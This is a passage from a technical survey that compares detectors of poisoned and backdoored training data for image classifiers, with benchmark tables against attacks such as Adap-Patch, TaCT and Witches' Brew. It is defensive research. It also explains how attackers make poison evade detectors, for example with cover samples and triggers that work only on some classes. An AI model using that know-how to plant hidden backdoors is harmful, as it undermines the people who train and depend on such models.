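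The reclassification rule takes the most computation, since it needs another training run for each cluster or set of clusters under suspicion. It can also reveal which class the poisoned pictures came from. Looking at the clusters can confirm a suspicion with less computation. Chen and colleagues shrink the pictures in a cluster and arrange them in a mosaic. In one mosaic of supposed speed-limit signs, a person can immediately see stop signs with a Post-it on them.

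The method depends on the split between poisoned and clean samples being the most natural way to divide the class. In the stretched example, k-means would separate the upper pictures from the lower ones and put both poisoned pictures in the same cluster, because that division leaves the points closer to their cluster centres. A very small poisoned group is easy to miss for the same reason. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that the groups also separate poorly when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel on CIFAR-10. Reclassification rules also work badly with clean-label attacks. A truck with a distorted surface and a trigger is still a truck, so a model trained without that picture may well give it its existing label.

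In *Demon in the Variant*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) investigated why poisoned samples form a separate group. They put a trigger on 200 pictures of one type of road sign from GTSRB, about 0.5% of the training data, and labeled them as another type. The trained model gave the attacker's label to 55% of triggered pictures across all types of sign, although it had seen the trigger on only one type. When they put the trigger on random images that showed no road sign, the model gave the attacker's label at least 98.7% of the time. The trigger therefore dominated the model's representation of a picture. An attacker can weaken this dominance by training the model to respond to the trigger only on pictures from certain classes. Poisoned and clean representations then overlap, and Activation Clustering can no longer tell them apart.

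Their own detector, SCAn, doesn't need the two groups to be visibly separate. It treats each representation as the sum of two parts:

$$r = \mu_t + e$$

All images in class $t$ share the identity $\mu_t$, while the variation $e$ differs from image to image. In face recognition, the identity is a person's features, and the variation includes pose, lighting and expression. SCAn assumes that variation follows the same pattern in every class, since anyone can smile or turn their head, so it can use all the classes together to estimate normal variation. Poisoning one class would have little effect on this estimate, and Tang and colleagues make it from a separate set of clean samples anyway.

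For each class, SCAn tests whether the samples share one identity plus normal variation or are a mixture of two identities with the same kind of variation. To fit the mixture, it randomly assigns the samples to two groups, estimates each group's identity, moves each sample to the group that fits it better, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. A likelihood-ratio test then measures how much better the mixture fits the data than a single identity does. If the improvement is large enough, SCAn reports the class as contaminated, and the final groups show which samples belong together.

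The reassignment step accounts for normal variation, much as whitening does in SPECTRE. If clean pictures in other classes also vary widely in the vertical direction, a wide vertical spread in the airplane class is no reason to split it, but a small horizontal gap might be.

The assumption of universal variation fits faces and road signs, which all change in similar ways with angle and light. Tang and colleagues believe it holds for many other classification tasks too. It seems less likely to hold for CIFAR-10, where airplanes appear mostly against the sky and frogs can be almost any colour. A class whose clean members vary in an unusual way, or fall into two natural types, could look like a mixture of clean and poisoned samples.

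### Predictions that stay too certain

STRIP (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses only the model's predictions. The paper illustrates this with a model that classifies handwritten digits and predicts 7 whenever a small square appears in the corner. They blend a picture of an 8 with pictures of a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7. The predictions vary across the blends if the 8 is clean, but they are always 7 if it has the square, because the square is still visible in each blend.

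STRIP measures this with entropy, which is low when the model is certain. For $N$ blends and $M$ classes, where $y_{n,i}$ is the probability the model gives class $i$ for blend $n$, the score is

$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_{n,i}\log_2 y_{n,i}$$

If the model is completely certain about every blend, $H$ is 0. If it always divides its confidence evenly among ten classes, $H$ is about 3.3. The formula averages the uncertainty of the individual predictions and doesn't measure whether they agree, so a model that confidently called one blend a 5 and the next a 3 would also have a low score. But blending usually makes the model less certain about clean pictures. On CIFAR-10 with one trigger, the lowest score among 2,000 clean pictures was 0.029, and the highest among 2,000 triggered pictures was below 0.00000001.

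STRIP assumes that the trigger works on any picture and survives blending. The first assumption fails for a backdoor that works only on certain classes, because blending a triggered picture with one from another class can stop the backdoor from working. Gao and colleagues exclude such attacks from their threat model. They tested one on CIFAR-10 and found that the scores of triggered and clean pictures still had visibly different distributions, but they think a defender would need examples of triggered pictures to use this difference, and a defender normally has none.

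Evidence conflicts on whether STRIP can detect triggers that cover the whole picture. Gao and colleagues blended a faint image of Hello Kitty into entire pictures and could still separate them perfectly from clean ones, though the margin was small. The highest score for a triggered picture was 0.0024, and the lowest for a clean one was 0.0035. Qi and colleagues consider such triggers a general weakness of the method. A faint pattern probably becomes harder to recognise when another picture covers it, whereas a solid patch in one corner remains fairly distinct. The Hello Kitty result therefore doesn't show that STRIP can detect large triggers in general.

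### Changing the training to expose the poison

All the detectors so far examine a model that the developer has trained normally on the poisoned data. Qi and colleagues call this a post-hoc approach. Its weakness is that the attacker can influence this model, and can design the poison so that the expected signal is faint. But the attacker can't control what the developer does after receiving the data, so Qi and colleagues argue that the developer should train a model solely to reveal poison. This model doesn't need to work as a classifier.

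Their method, Confusion Training, makes the model forget what ordinary pictures look like while it continues to recognise the trigger. It starts with a model trained normally on the suspect data. At each further training step, it combines a batch of suspect samples, with the labels they came with, and a batch of trusted clean samples with randomly chosen wrong labels. The quantity that training tries to reduce is

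$$\ell = \frac{\ell_{\text{suspect}} + (\lambda-1)\,\ell_{\text{confusion}}}{\lambda}$$

where each $\ell$ on the right is the model's prediction error on one of the two batches. The weight $\lambda - 1$ is greater than 1, so the wrong labels have more influence than the suspect data. A clean airplane in the suspect data teaches the model that wings mean "airplane", but the trusted airplanes, with labels such as "frog" and "ship", teach it the opposite. The patch never appears in the trusted pictures, so nothing contradicts the lesson that the patch means "airplane". By the end, the model gets most clean samples wrong and most poisoned samples "right", according to the attacker's labels. The detector flags the samples whose labels match the model's answers.

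The method draws new wrong labels at every step because a network could memorise fixed ones along with the whole suspect dataset. Every sample would then match its label, and the detector would flag everything. The random labels also exclude the correct one. A model guessing at random among ten classes would match a clean sample's label 10% of the time, and training it away from the correct answer can reduce the false positive rate below that. Qi and colleagues repeat the process for several rounds. After each round, they drop the samples the model fits worst, which are mostly clean, so the next round trains on data with a higher concentration of poison. Finally, a test similar to SCAn's identifies the classes the attacker may be targeting, and the detector ignores the others.

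Confusion Training assumes that the model can learn the trigger separately from the normal features of the target class. A trigger designed to resemble those features breaks this assumption, because training on wrong labels then weakens the link between the trigger and its label too. Pan, Zeng and colleagues (2023) raise this objection in *ASSET* about a clean-label attack, and also report that the method needs careful tuning and that its performance varies considerably with the poison rate. Their claim that it needs at least 2,000 labelled clean samples is less convincing, because Qi and colleagues use as few as 250 on CIFAR-10 and don't need their labels, since the model they start from can supply labels that are accurate enough. The samples do have to be free of triggers, because training on an image that has both the trigger and a random label would teach the model to ignore the trigger.

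ASSET, the alternative that Pan and colleagues propose, trains a model towards opposite goals on trusted and suspect data. One possible measure is how unevenly the model distributes its raw scores among the classes:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{var}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(f(x)_i - \overline{f(x)}\big)^2$$

Here $f(x)_i$ is the score for class $i$, $k$ is the number of classes, and the bar denotes the average over classes. ASSET alternates between a step that reduces this measure on trusted samples and a step that increases it on suspect samples. The clean samples in the suspect data resemble the trusted ones, so the two steps roughly cancel for them. Nothing cancels the second step for the poisoned samples, so they end up with high values of the measure. Neither step requires labels, so ASSET can also screen the unlabelled data that developers use to pre-train some networks. If the suspect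 data has labels, Pan and colleagues use the ordinary prediction error in the second step because it gives good results faster.

The cancellation works badly when there is very little poison or when the model learns the trigger slowly, because the second step then mostly affects clean samples. ASSET therefore first finds the most suspicious samples in each batch. It takes the outputs of a model trained on the poisoned data and trains a small network on them to output 0 for samples from the trusted set and 1 for samples from the suspect set. The network can't classify a clean sample with confidence, since it could have come from either set, but it can do so for a poisoned one. ASSET then applies the second step only to the samples that the network labels 1 with the highest confidence.

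To set the final threshold, ASSET ignores the half of the data with the highest values, fits a bell curve to the rest, and flags every sample that would be extremely improbable under that curve. This requires no estimate of the poison rate, as long as less than half the data is poisoned. But ASSET also needs trusted samples that closely match the clean part of the suspect data. In the experiments, both came from the same image collection. If a developer used photographs from a different camera, the two steps might not cancel for clean suspect samples, and ASSET could wrongly flag them.

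Pan and colleagues argue that a perfect detector exists if poisoned samples never occur naturally among clean ones, because the two distributions then don't overlap. This follows from a standard result in statistics, but it doesn't show that ASSET or any other method can find that detector from 1,000 trusted samples.

### Finding clean samples instead

Several of these methods would be useless if the trusted samples were themselves poisoned. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) tested how much contamination a defence can tolerate. A detector based on frequency patterns caught 99.95% of poisoned samples when it had 100 clean trusted pictures, but only 3.11% after one of those pictures was replaced with a poisoned one. People can't be relied on to prevent this by checking the pictures. In the same study, human inspectors were good at finding samples with wrong labels, though they missed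 some. They did little better than chance when the attacker had made slight changes to the pictures and left the labels alone.

Meta-Sift finds trusted samples within the suspect dataset itself. It only has to find some samples that are certainly clean, whereas a detector tries to find all the poison. According to Zeng and colleagues, a set smaller than 1% of the training data is enough for some defences. Meta-Sift looks for the split of the dataset that makes a model trained on one part do as badly as possible on the other. If one part contains only clean pictures and the other contains frogs labelled "airplane", a model trained on the first part will make many errors on the second. There are too many possible splits to try them all, so Meta-Sift gives each sample an adjustable weight for how likely it is to belong to the clean part, and gradually improves the weights during training. It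 repeats this with slightly altered versions of each picture and combines the results before choosing the samples.

Meta-Sift assumes that a model trained on clean data makes larger errors on poisoned samples than on clean ones. This is easy to accept for wrong labels but less obvious for clean-label attacks, since a model that has never seen the trigger might still recognise the object underneath it. Zeng and colleagues argue that all existing attacks shift the data enough to matter, and report that every sample Meta-Sift selected was clean under a wide range of attacks, including some that left the labels unchanged. Unusual but harmless pictures could also cause large errors. Meta-Sift doesn't need to select them, but the trusted set may then contain too few of them, and a detector that uses it might treat rare clean samples as poison.

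### What the developer has to supply

| Method | Trusted clean samples | Knowledge of the amount of poison | Main computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | None | Upper limit on the number of poisoned samples | One training run, then one decomposition per class |
| SPECTRE | None | Poisoned share of the target class | One training run, then robust estimation |
| Activation Clustering | None, though they help to set a cutoff | An upper limit for the size rule; under half of the class for the silhouette rule | One training run and clustering; more training for reclassification |
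| SCAn | 1% to 10% of the size of the training set in tests | None | One training run, then repeated fitting in each class |
| STRIP | A small set for blending and for the threshold | None | One training run, then 10 to 100 extra predictions per sample |
| Confusion Training | 250 to 2,000 for CIFAR-10, without labels | Less than half of the dataset | One training run, then several rounds of special training |
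| ASSET | 1,000 in the main tests, without labels | Less than half of the dataset | One training run, then a second model with a small network trained inside each step |
| Meta-Sift | None | None | Training with adjustable sample weights, repeated on altered pictures |

The methods that need no trusted samples tend to need a rough estimate of how much poison there is, and a developer may have neither trusted samples nor an estimate. Meta-Sift's output can serve as the trusted set for SCAn, Confusion Training or ASSET. Any poison that Meta-Sift misses then ends up in the set that the detector treats as clean, so Meta-Sift's errors add to the detector's own.

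For most of these methods, the largest fixed computation is training a network on the suspect data, and the developer has to train again after removing the flagged samples. Scoring can be quick. Gao and colleagues needed about 6 milliseconds to make and classify ten blends of a road sign, so 50,000 pictures would take around five minutes on the same hardware. With a hundred blends per picture, the same set would need 5 million predictions. Qi and colleagues point out that a small, fast network can do the screening even if the developer wants a much larger final model.

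## Which attacks make up a suite, and how do detectors score against them?

An attack suite is the list of attacks, with their settings, that an evaluator runs against a detector. The evaluator poisons a fresh copy of the dataset with each attack, runs the detector on it, and records the TPR and FPR. A useful suite contains attacks that break the assumptions of different detectors.

### The usual attacks

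Nearly every suite includes BadNets, and many include Trojan. Each attack adds its own small, visible patch to every image it poisons, which suits detectors designed to find one strong trigger in one place.

Blend mixes a faint second image into the whole of each poisoned picture. It tests detectors such as SentiNet and STRIP, which work best against a small, solid patch.

CL and SIG are clean-label attacks, so they test whether a detector depends on wrong labels. CL, by Turner and colleagues, uses distorted pictures, and SIG adds a faint wave pattern to pictures of the target class.

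The Dynamic, ISSBA and WaNet attacks use triggers that vary from picture to picture, so a detector can't rely on poisoned samples sharing a fixed pattern. Dynamic generates a different pattern for each picture, ISSBA adds an invisible pattern, and WaNet warps the picture slightly.

TaCT is source-specific, meaning its trigger works only on pictures from a chosen class. The attacker also puts the trigger on some pictures from other classes and leaves their labels correct. These pictures, called cover samples, teach the model to ignore the trigger in those classes.

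Adap-Patch, which uses patches, and Adap-Blend, which uses a blended image, also include cover samples. Both are meant to make the latent representations of poisoned and clean samples overlap, which weakens every detector that relies on a separation between them. Qi and three co-authors of the Confusion Training study designed both attacks in earlier work.

Many attacks have more than one of these properties. SIG, for example, leaves labels correct and spreads a faint trigger over the whole picture, so a detector could miss it for either reason. Comparing similar attacks helps separate the causes. BadNets and Adap-Patch both use patches, but at the same poison rate, Spectral Signatures caught 100% of the poison from BadNets and 1.1% from Adap-Patch. Adap-Patch's weaker latent separation explains this large drop, which probably isn't due to the trigger's visibility.

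### Eleven attacks on CIFAR-10

Qi and colleagues ran all eleven of these attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine on GTSRB, three times each. They left CL and ISSBA out for GTSRB because the original papers released poisoned data or models only for CIFAR-10. For each attack, they tried to find the lowest poison rate at which it still worked well, since a careful attacker would prefer to alter few samples and small amounts of poison are harder to detect. They call a detector successful against an attack if its TPR is above 80%.

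The table gives the mean TPR and FPR on CIFAR-10, in percent, for five of the eight detectors they compared.

| Attack | Poison rate | STRIP | Spectral Signatures | SCAn | SPECTRE | Confusion Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.3 | 100 / 10.1 | 100 / 4.2 | 100 / 1.5 | 100 / 2.0 | 100 / 1.0 |
| Trojan | 0.3 | 100 / 10.6 | 18.0 / 4.5 | 100 / 1.9 | 100 / 2.0 | 100 / 1.8 |
| Blend | 0.3 | 14.0 / 10.0 | 91.8 / 4.2 | 93.1 / 0 | 100 / 2.0 | 100 / 1.6 |
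| CL | 0.3 | 100 / 10.3 | 58.7 / 4.3 | 100 / 1.9 | 100 / 2.0 | 100 / 0.7 |
| SIG | 2.0 | 97.5 / 9.5 | 99.0 / 28.6 | 98.0 / 0 | 99.0 / 13.3 | 100 / 0.3 |
| Dynamic | 0.3 | 99.8 / 10.0 | 68.0 / 4.3 | 96.0 / 0 | 100 / 2.0 | 99.8 / 1.4 |
| ISSBA | 2.0 | 67.4 / 10.0 | 94.7 / 28.7 | 92.4 / 0 | 92.8 / 9.3 | 100 / 0.7 |
| WaNet | 5.0 | 4.3 / 9.7 | 87.2 / 48.0 | 87.7 / 0 | 88.7 / 22.7 | 96.5 / 0.3 |
| TaCT | 0.3 | 50.7 / 9.8 | 25.3 / 4.4 | 0 / 1.6 | 100 / 2.0 | 100 / 1.5 |
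| Adap-Patch | 0.3 | 0.5 / 10.4 | 1.1 / 4.5 | 0 / 2.0 | 77.8 / 2.0 | 96.0 / 2.8 |
| Adap-Blend | 0.3 | 0.9 / 9.9 | 51.6 / 4.4 | 0 / 1.6 | 90.2 / 2.0 | 96.2 / 3.5 |

All five detectors catch every BadNets sample, so a suite with only that attack would give them all the same TPR. Their scores differ much more in the last four rows. STRIP does worse than random removal against WaNet, Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend, where it flags a larger share of clean pictures than of poisoned ones.

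SCAn's score of zero against TaCT is surprising, because Tang and colleagues designed SCAn to handle such attacks. On GTSRB, it caught 100% of the TaCT poison. The difference may arise because SCAn's assumption about variation suits road signs better than CIFAR-10, though Qi and colleagues didn't test this.

Three of the detectors received information that a developer wouldn't have. Qi and colleagues gave Spectral Signatures and SPECTRE the true number of poisoned samples. They also gave SentiNet, which isn't in the table, the exact location of the trigger whenever it was a patch. SentiNet caught 94.4% of the poison from Adap-Patch but only 1.4% from Adap-Blend, where it had to find the important region itself. Its high scores on patches therefore come partly from information that the attacker would keep secret.

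For attacks with cover samples, Qi and colleagues count only pictures that have both the trigger and the target label toward the poison rate. In the WaNet runs, these pictures made up 5% of the data, and cover samples made up another 10%. A detector therefore gets no credit for finding a cover sample, and flagging one presumably counts as a false positive, even though the attacker altered it.

Qi and colleagues also tested the three strongest detectors, SCAn, SPECTRE and Confusion Training, on CIFAR-10 at poison rates from 0.1% to 10%, within the limits of each attack. Confusion Training's detection rate stayed close to 100% against most attacks. At 0.1%, or 50 pictures, it missed more of the poison from SIG, Dynamic, Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend. It was stable when the network used for screening was ResNet-18 or MobileNetV2 but often failed with VGG16 and DenseNet121, which Qi and colleagues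 attribute to those networks being harder to train. A detection rate would therefore need to be measured again if the detector, the attack or the conditions changed.

Their suite was much shorter for larger or different datasets. On ImageNet, they tested Confusion Training only against BadNets, Trojan and Blend, and it caught at least 99.5% of the poison from each. On 600,000 records of harmless and malicious software, it caught at least 99.8% of the poison from two attacks designed for such data. These results show that the method can work on larger datasets and on data other than images, but the tests included none of the attacks that were hardest for the other detectors to catch on CIFAR-10.

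### SPECTRE on two datasets

On CIFAR-10, SPECTRE has an average TPR of 95.3% over the eleven attacks and misses the 80% cutoff only against Adap-Patch, by about two points. On GTSRB, its average is 48.3%. It catches more than 98% of the poison from each of BadNets, Blend, Trojan and Dynamic, 39.1% from SIG, and none from WaNet, TaCT, Adap-Patch or Adap-Blend.

Qi and colleagues attribute the difference to the latent representations, which separate poisoned from clean samples less clearly on GTSRB than on CIFAR-10. That explains lower scores, but not exact zeros in all three runs of four attacks. The zeros probably occur because, in these tests, SPECTRE ranked the classes by how suspicious they appeared and discarded samples only from the top half. If the target class ranked in the bottom half, SPECTRE would keep every poisoned sample, even if it could have separated them from the clean samples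 in that class.

Some of the GTSRB attacks were also weak. Without any defence, SIG and Adap-Patch worked on only about 53% of triggered pictures and WaNet on 70%, whereas every attack on CIFAR-10 worked on at least 80%. Missing an attack that often fails is less serious, but only two of the four attacks on which SPECTRE scored zero were weak. The other two, TaCT and Adap-Blend, worked on 99.8% and 93.9% of triggered pictures.

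### Three ways to summarise a suite

The usual summaries of a detector's results on a suite are the mean TPR, the lowest TPR, and the number of attacks on which the TPR exceeds a cutoff. The next table gives all three for the eight detectors, using the figures Qi and colleagues reported. The percentages in brackets are mean FPRs.

| Detector | CIFAR-10: mean | Lowest | Above 80% | GTSRB: mean | Lowest | Above 80% |
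|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confusion Training | 99.0% (1.4%) | 96.0% | 11 of 11 | 98.9% (1.2%) | 94.2% | 9 of 9 |
| SPECTRE | 95.3% (5.6%) | 77.8% | 10 of 11 | 48.3% (6.2%) | 0% | 4 of 9 |
| Frequency | 78.2% (1.8%) | 6.1% | 7 of 11 | 80.5% (35.1%) | 33.9% | 5 of 9 |
| SCAn | 69.7% (1.0%) | 0% | 8 of 11 | 70.0% (1.2%) | 0% | 5 of 9 |
| Spectral Signatures | 63.2% (12.7%) | 1.1% | 5 of 11 | 78.1% (33.4%) | 43.4% | 5 of 9 |
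| STRIP | 57.7% (10.0%) | 0.5% | 5 of 11 | 50.8% (11.0%) | 2.6% | 3 of 9 |
| SentiNet | 49.6% (5.0%) | 1.4% | 5 of 11 | 49.8% (5.0%) | 0.1% | 3 of 9 |
| Activation Clustering | 41.2% (3.7%) | 0% | 4 of 11 | 62.0% (6.9%) | 0% | 6 of 9 |

A detector's mean score can be far from its score on any single attack. SCAn catches an average of 69.7% of the poison on CIFAR-10, but against each attack it caught either none or at least 87.7%. This is typical of detectors that first pick out suspicious classes, because they miss all the poison if they pick the wrong class.

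The mean also weights each attack equally, however many poisoned pictures the attack uses. The eleven CIFAR-10 attacks use 5,700 poisoned pictures, 2,500 of them from WaNet. Pooling them all would lower STRIP's detection rate from 57.7% to about 43%, because STRIP catches so few of the WaNet pictures. Equal weights make more sense here, since an attacker needs only one attack to work and 150 pictures may be enough for it.

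For the same reason, the lowest TPR is the most relevant summary when an attacker can choose among the attacks and knows which detector the developer uses. However, on CIFAR-10 it is zero for both SCAn and Activation Clustering, although SCAn succeeds against twice as many attacks. The lowest TPR also depends heavily on a single result, which may be an average of only three runs, and it can only stay the same or fall as attacks are added to the suite. When Qi and colleagues tried Confusion Training on two more CIFAR-10 attacks outside the main comparison, its TPR was 86.6% against one with a different target for each original class and 83.6% against one that uses rotation as the trigger, both below its previous minimum of 96.0%.

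Counting the attacks above a cutoff gives one bad result less influence than averaging does, and it can change the ranking. On CIFAR-10, Frequency, the detector based on frequency patterns, has a higher mean TPR than SCAn but exceeds 80% on fewer attacks. However, a near miss counts the same as a complete failure. Frequency passes against ISSBA with 80.3% and fails against Adap-Blend with 78.0%, a difference that has little practical meaning. Raising the cutoff to 95% would reduce SPECTRE's count on CIFAR-10 from ten to seven, while Confusion Training would still pass all eleven.

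An 80% TPR would leave 30 poisoned pictures in the BadNets test and 500 in the WaNet test. TPR doesn't measure whether the attack still works with those pictures left in.

All three summaries leave out false positives. Frequency has the second-highest mean TPR on GTSRB, but also the highest mean FPR. Against WaNet, it flagged 33.9% of the poisoned pictures and 40.7% of the clean ones, which is worse than chance. Activation Clustering has a lower mean TPR than Frequency on GTSRB, but it succeeds against one more attack and flags about a fifth as many clean pictures.

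Confusion Training ranks first in the table by every summary of TPR. Qi and colleagues, who propose it, also chose the attacks and ran the competing methods themselves, though they say they followed the original papers and published code when setting up those methods.

### A newer detector and a different suite

A more recent comparison gives Confusion Training a weaker result. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, propose a detector that tries to remove everything normal from a sample's latent representation and examine what is left. The developer trains a model on the suspect data and collects the representations of some trusted clean samples from each class. For each suspect sample, SCR then finds the mixture of trusted samples with the same label that comes closest to it, and subtracts that mixture:

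$$r_i = h_i - \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,h_j^{\text{trusted}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij}\ge 0,\quad \sum_j \alpha_{ij}=1$$

Here $h_i$ is the suspect sample's representation, the weights $\alpha_{ij}$ define the mixture, and $r_i$ is the residual. SCR checks whether many residuals in a class point in the same direction, as they would if the same trigger had shifted them all. A large residual alone isn't enough for a flag, because an unusual clean picture may also be hard to reconstruct. SCR inspects only classes in which the shared shift is far stronger than in a typical class. Within those classes, it flags samples whose residuals extend past a threshold in the shared direction, which it calculates from the trusted samples.

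The stretched example on which Spectral Signatures failed shows why the subtraction can help. Suppose the trusted pictures are at (1, 3), (1, −3), (−1, 3) and (−1, −3). Any clean picture within the rectangle they form can be reproduced by a mixture of them, so its residual is zero, however much the clean pictures vary vertically. For the two poisoned pictures at (5, 0), the closest mixture is (1, 0), so each has a residual of (4, 0). The subtraction removes the vertical variation and leaves only the shift caused by the poison.

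Yang and colleagues tested SCR and eight other detectors on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and Tiny ImageNet (200 classes). Their CIFAR-10 suite has twelve attacks, eight of which also appear in the suite that Qi and colleagues used, though two have different names. The other four are BPP, which reduces the number of distinct colour values in a picture; FTrojan, which alters its frequency patterns; COMBAT, a clean-label attack that trains a network to generate triggers; and BAAT, a clean-label attack whose triggers are meaningful attributes of the picture. Yang and colleagues kept only attacks that worked on more than 80% of triggered inputs without a defence, which excluded COMBAT, CL and SIG from the CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet suites and left nine attacks in each.

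The table shows mean TPR and FPR over ten runs per attack for SCR and three of the other methods. SAM-Beatrix looks for unusual combinations of activity in the network after training meant to make backdoors more visible.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Lowest TPR | Above 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | 99.7% / 2.0% | 99.9% / 0.4% | 99.8% / 0.2% | 98.2% | 30 of 30 |
| Confusion Training | 80.3% / 2.8% | 62.0% / 1.3% | 87.0% / 1.2% | 0% | 23 of 30 |
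| SPECTRE | 86.0% / 3.1% | 65.6% / 0.6% | 66.1% / 0.3% | 17.2% | 19 of 30 |
| SAM-Beatrix | 83.2% / 5.0% | 68.8% / 5.1% | 77.8% / 5.0% | 17.6% | 16 of 30 |

On every dataset, each of the eight other detectors fell below 80% against at least one attack. Confusion Training caught none of the BAAT poison on Tiny ImageNet, although it caught 100% on CIFAR-10 and 98% on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, it caught none of the BPP or Adap-Blend poison, even though Qi and colleagues had measured 96.2% against Adap-Blend on the same dataset.

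When Yang and colleagues gave SPECTRE the attacker's target class and the number of poisoned samples, it still missed much of the poison from some attacks but never scored zero. This is consistent with the explanation for its zeros on GTSRB.

SCR's scores depend on its assumption that an attack has a single target class. It compares the shift in each class with the shift in the others, so if an attacker targeted most of the classes at once, none might stand out. The comparison also keeps the FPR low. When Yang and colleagues removed it and let SCR flag samples in every class, the mean FPR rose to between 47% and 63%.

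This also concentrates the remaining false positives. If they all fall in the target class, an FPR of 2% on CIFAR-10 amounts to nearly a fifth of that class's clean images. The 5.9% FPR against TaCT would amount to more than half. On unpoisoned versions of the three datasets, SCR flagged no classes and discarded nothing.

The trusted set can be large. Thirty samples per class means 300 for CIFAR-10, but 3,000 for CIFAR-100 and 6,000 for Tiny ImageNet, which is 6% of the training data in each of the last two. However, SCR depends less on the network than Confusion Training did in its own study. SCR's mean TPR stayed above 98.9% with four networks, including VGG-16.

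Yang and colleagues ran this comparison for SCR themselves, as Qi and colleagues had done for Confusion Training, and each group found that only its own detector succeeded against every attack. Confusion Training succeeded in all 20 of its original tests, but not in every test once other researchers changed the suite and the settings. Nobody else has yet run a similar test of SCR, which succeeded in all 30 of its tests.

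### Poisoning without a trigger

All the attacks so far are backdoors. A suite of only backdoors can't show how well a detector finds poison that makes a model misclassify one particular, unaltered picture. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) presents an attack of this kind that works even when the victim trains a network from scratch, where older methods such as feature collision rarely succeed.

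An attacker might want a model to classify a particular picture of an otter as a dog. The attacker makes small changes to correctly labelled pictures of dogs, so that training on them pushes the network's weights in the same direction as training on the otter with the label "dog" would. Adding the mislabelled otter itself to the training set would be the most direct method, but a person might notice it. With 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set poisoned, the attack succeeded against ResNet-18 in about 90% of attempts.

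Geiping and colleagues tested whether an outlier filter could find these pictures. They poisoned 4% of CIFAR-10, or 2,000 pictures, and averaged the results over six attacks. The filter did only slightly better than chance. When it removed 500 pictures, it caught 248 (12.4%) of the poisoned pictures, compared with an expected 200 (10%) for random removal. When it removed 1,000, it caught 467 (23.4%), compared with 400 (20%).

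Even this small advantage apparently depended on knowing which class contained the poison, which a defender wouldn't know. Random removal would find 200 poisoned pictures among 500 only if 40% of the inspected pictures were poisoned. That matches a single CIFAR-10 class of 5,000 pictures that includes all 2,000 poisoned ones, so the filter was apparently run only on that class. The filter did poorly because the poisoned dogs have much the same latent representations as ordinary dogs. Unlike feature collision, the attack doesn't move them towards the otter. The test covers only one kind of filter, so it doesn't show that every detector would do as badly.

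*SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) does much better by using a small set of verified examples, some clean and some poisoned, which it assumes the developer already has. SAGE trains a network on a separate image collection to place similar pictures close together. It then scores each suspect picture by a vote of the verified examples, weighted by their similarity to that picture. On CIFAR-10, it found at least 480 of 500 poisoned pictures from each of three triggerless attacks, including the one in *Witches' Brew*, and discarded less than 2% of the training data.

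That is a detection rate of at least 96%, but SAGE's task was easier than the outlier filter's because SAGE starts with examples of the poison and the filter had none. Finding those first examples may be the hardest part, since people miss most poisoned pictures of this kind on inspection. Han and colleagues suggest that investigations after an attack could supply these examples, which would make the method more useful for cleaning a dataset already known to be poisoned than for screening a new one.

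## Does a high detection rate mean the attack has been stopped?

Even when the detection rate is high, a backdoor can still form from the poisoned samples that the detector misses. To check whether it does, an evaluator needs to delete every flagged sample, train a new model from scratch on the rest, and measure the new model's ASR and clean accuracy. Qi and colleagues did this three times for every detector and attack in their main comparison, always using ResNet-18. They call a defence successful if the new model's ASR is below 20%.

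On CIFAR-10, that test and their 80% cutoff for the TPR give the same result for nearly all of the 88 pairs of detector and attack. Most of those pairs are easy to classify, though, because the detector found either almost all of the poison or very little of it. The two measures give different results for some pairs between these extremes, sometimes at detection rates well above 90%.

The fair baseline for a retrained model's attack success rate (ASR) is the ASR of a model trained on unpoisoned data. Zero is too strict a target, because even a model that has never seen the trigger mistakes some triggered pictures for the target class. After SPECTRE removed every poisoned sample of the Dynamic attack, the retrained model's ASR was still 4.8%. With all the BadNets poison removed, the ASR was below 1%.

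Clean accuracy shows how much the clean-up harmed the model's normal performance. Spectral Signatures reduced the WaNet attack's ASR from about 94% to 3.6%, but it also discarded almost half of the clean images, and clean accuracy fell from 93.0% to 87.4%.

### Similar detection rates, different outcomes

The table shows some cases where the attack's outcome is hard to predict from the true positive rate (TPR). The number of poisoned pictures left is the number planted multiplied by one minus the mean TPR.

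| Dataset and attack | Detector | TPR | Poisoned pictures left | ASR without defence | ASR after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Blend | Spectral Signatures | 91.8% | 12 of 150 | 93.5% | 7.3% |
| CIFAR-10, Blend | Frequency | 90.7% | 14 of 150 | 93.5% | 33.7% |
| CIFAR-10, Adap-Patch | SPECTRE | 77.8% | 33 of 150 | 100% | 1.1% |
| CIFAR-10, Adap-Patch | Frequency | 65.3% | 52 of 150 | 100% | 98.5% |
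| CIFAR-10, WaNet | SCAn | 87.7% | 308 of 2,500 | 93.9% | 2.0% |
| GTSRB, Blend | SCAn | 95.5% | 18 of 392 | 98.2% | 37.0% |
| GTSRB, Blend | Activation Clustering | 95.6% | 17 of 392 | 98.2% | 71.8% |

SPECTRE misses the 80% TPR cutoff against Adap-Patch, yet the attack no longer works on the new model. Blend on the road signs is more worrying because four detectors comfortably pass the cutoff but none of them stopped the attack. Spectral Signatures and Frequency also caught over 93% of the poison there, but their new models had ASRs of 72.9% and 75.4%.

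The number of poisoned pictures left after the clean-up explains some of this. Adap-Patch may need more than 33 and fewer than 52, in which case a modest difference in TPR determines whether the attack succeeds. But the number needed varies widely between attacks. WaNet fails with about 300 left, while Blend on GTSRB often succeeds with 17. Qi and colleagues found that WaNet stops working below a poison rate of 2%, or 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, so a detector can miss hundreds and still stop the attack. WaNet's cover samples probably help the defender here. SCAn flagged none of them, so all 5,000 stayed in the training set and kept training the model to ignore the trigger. They outnumbered the poisoned pictures by two to one before the clean-up and by about sixteen to one after it.

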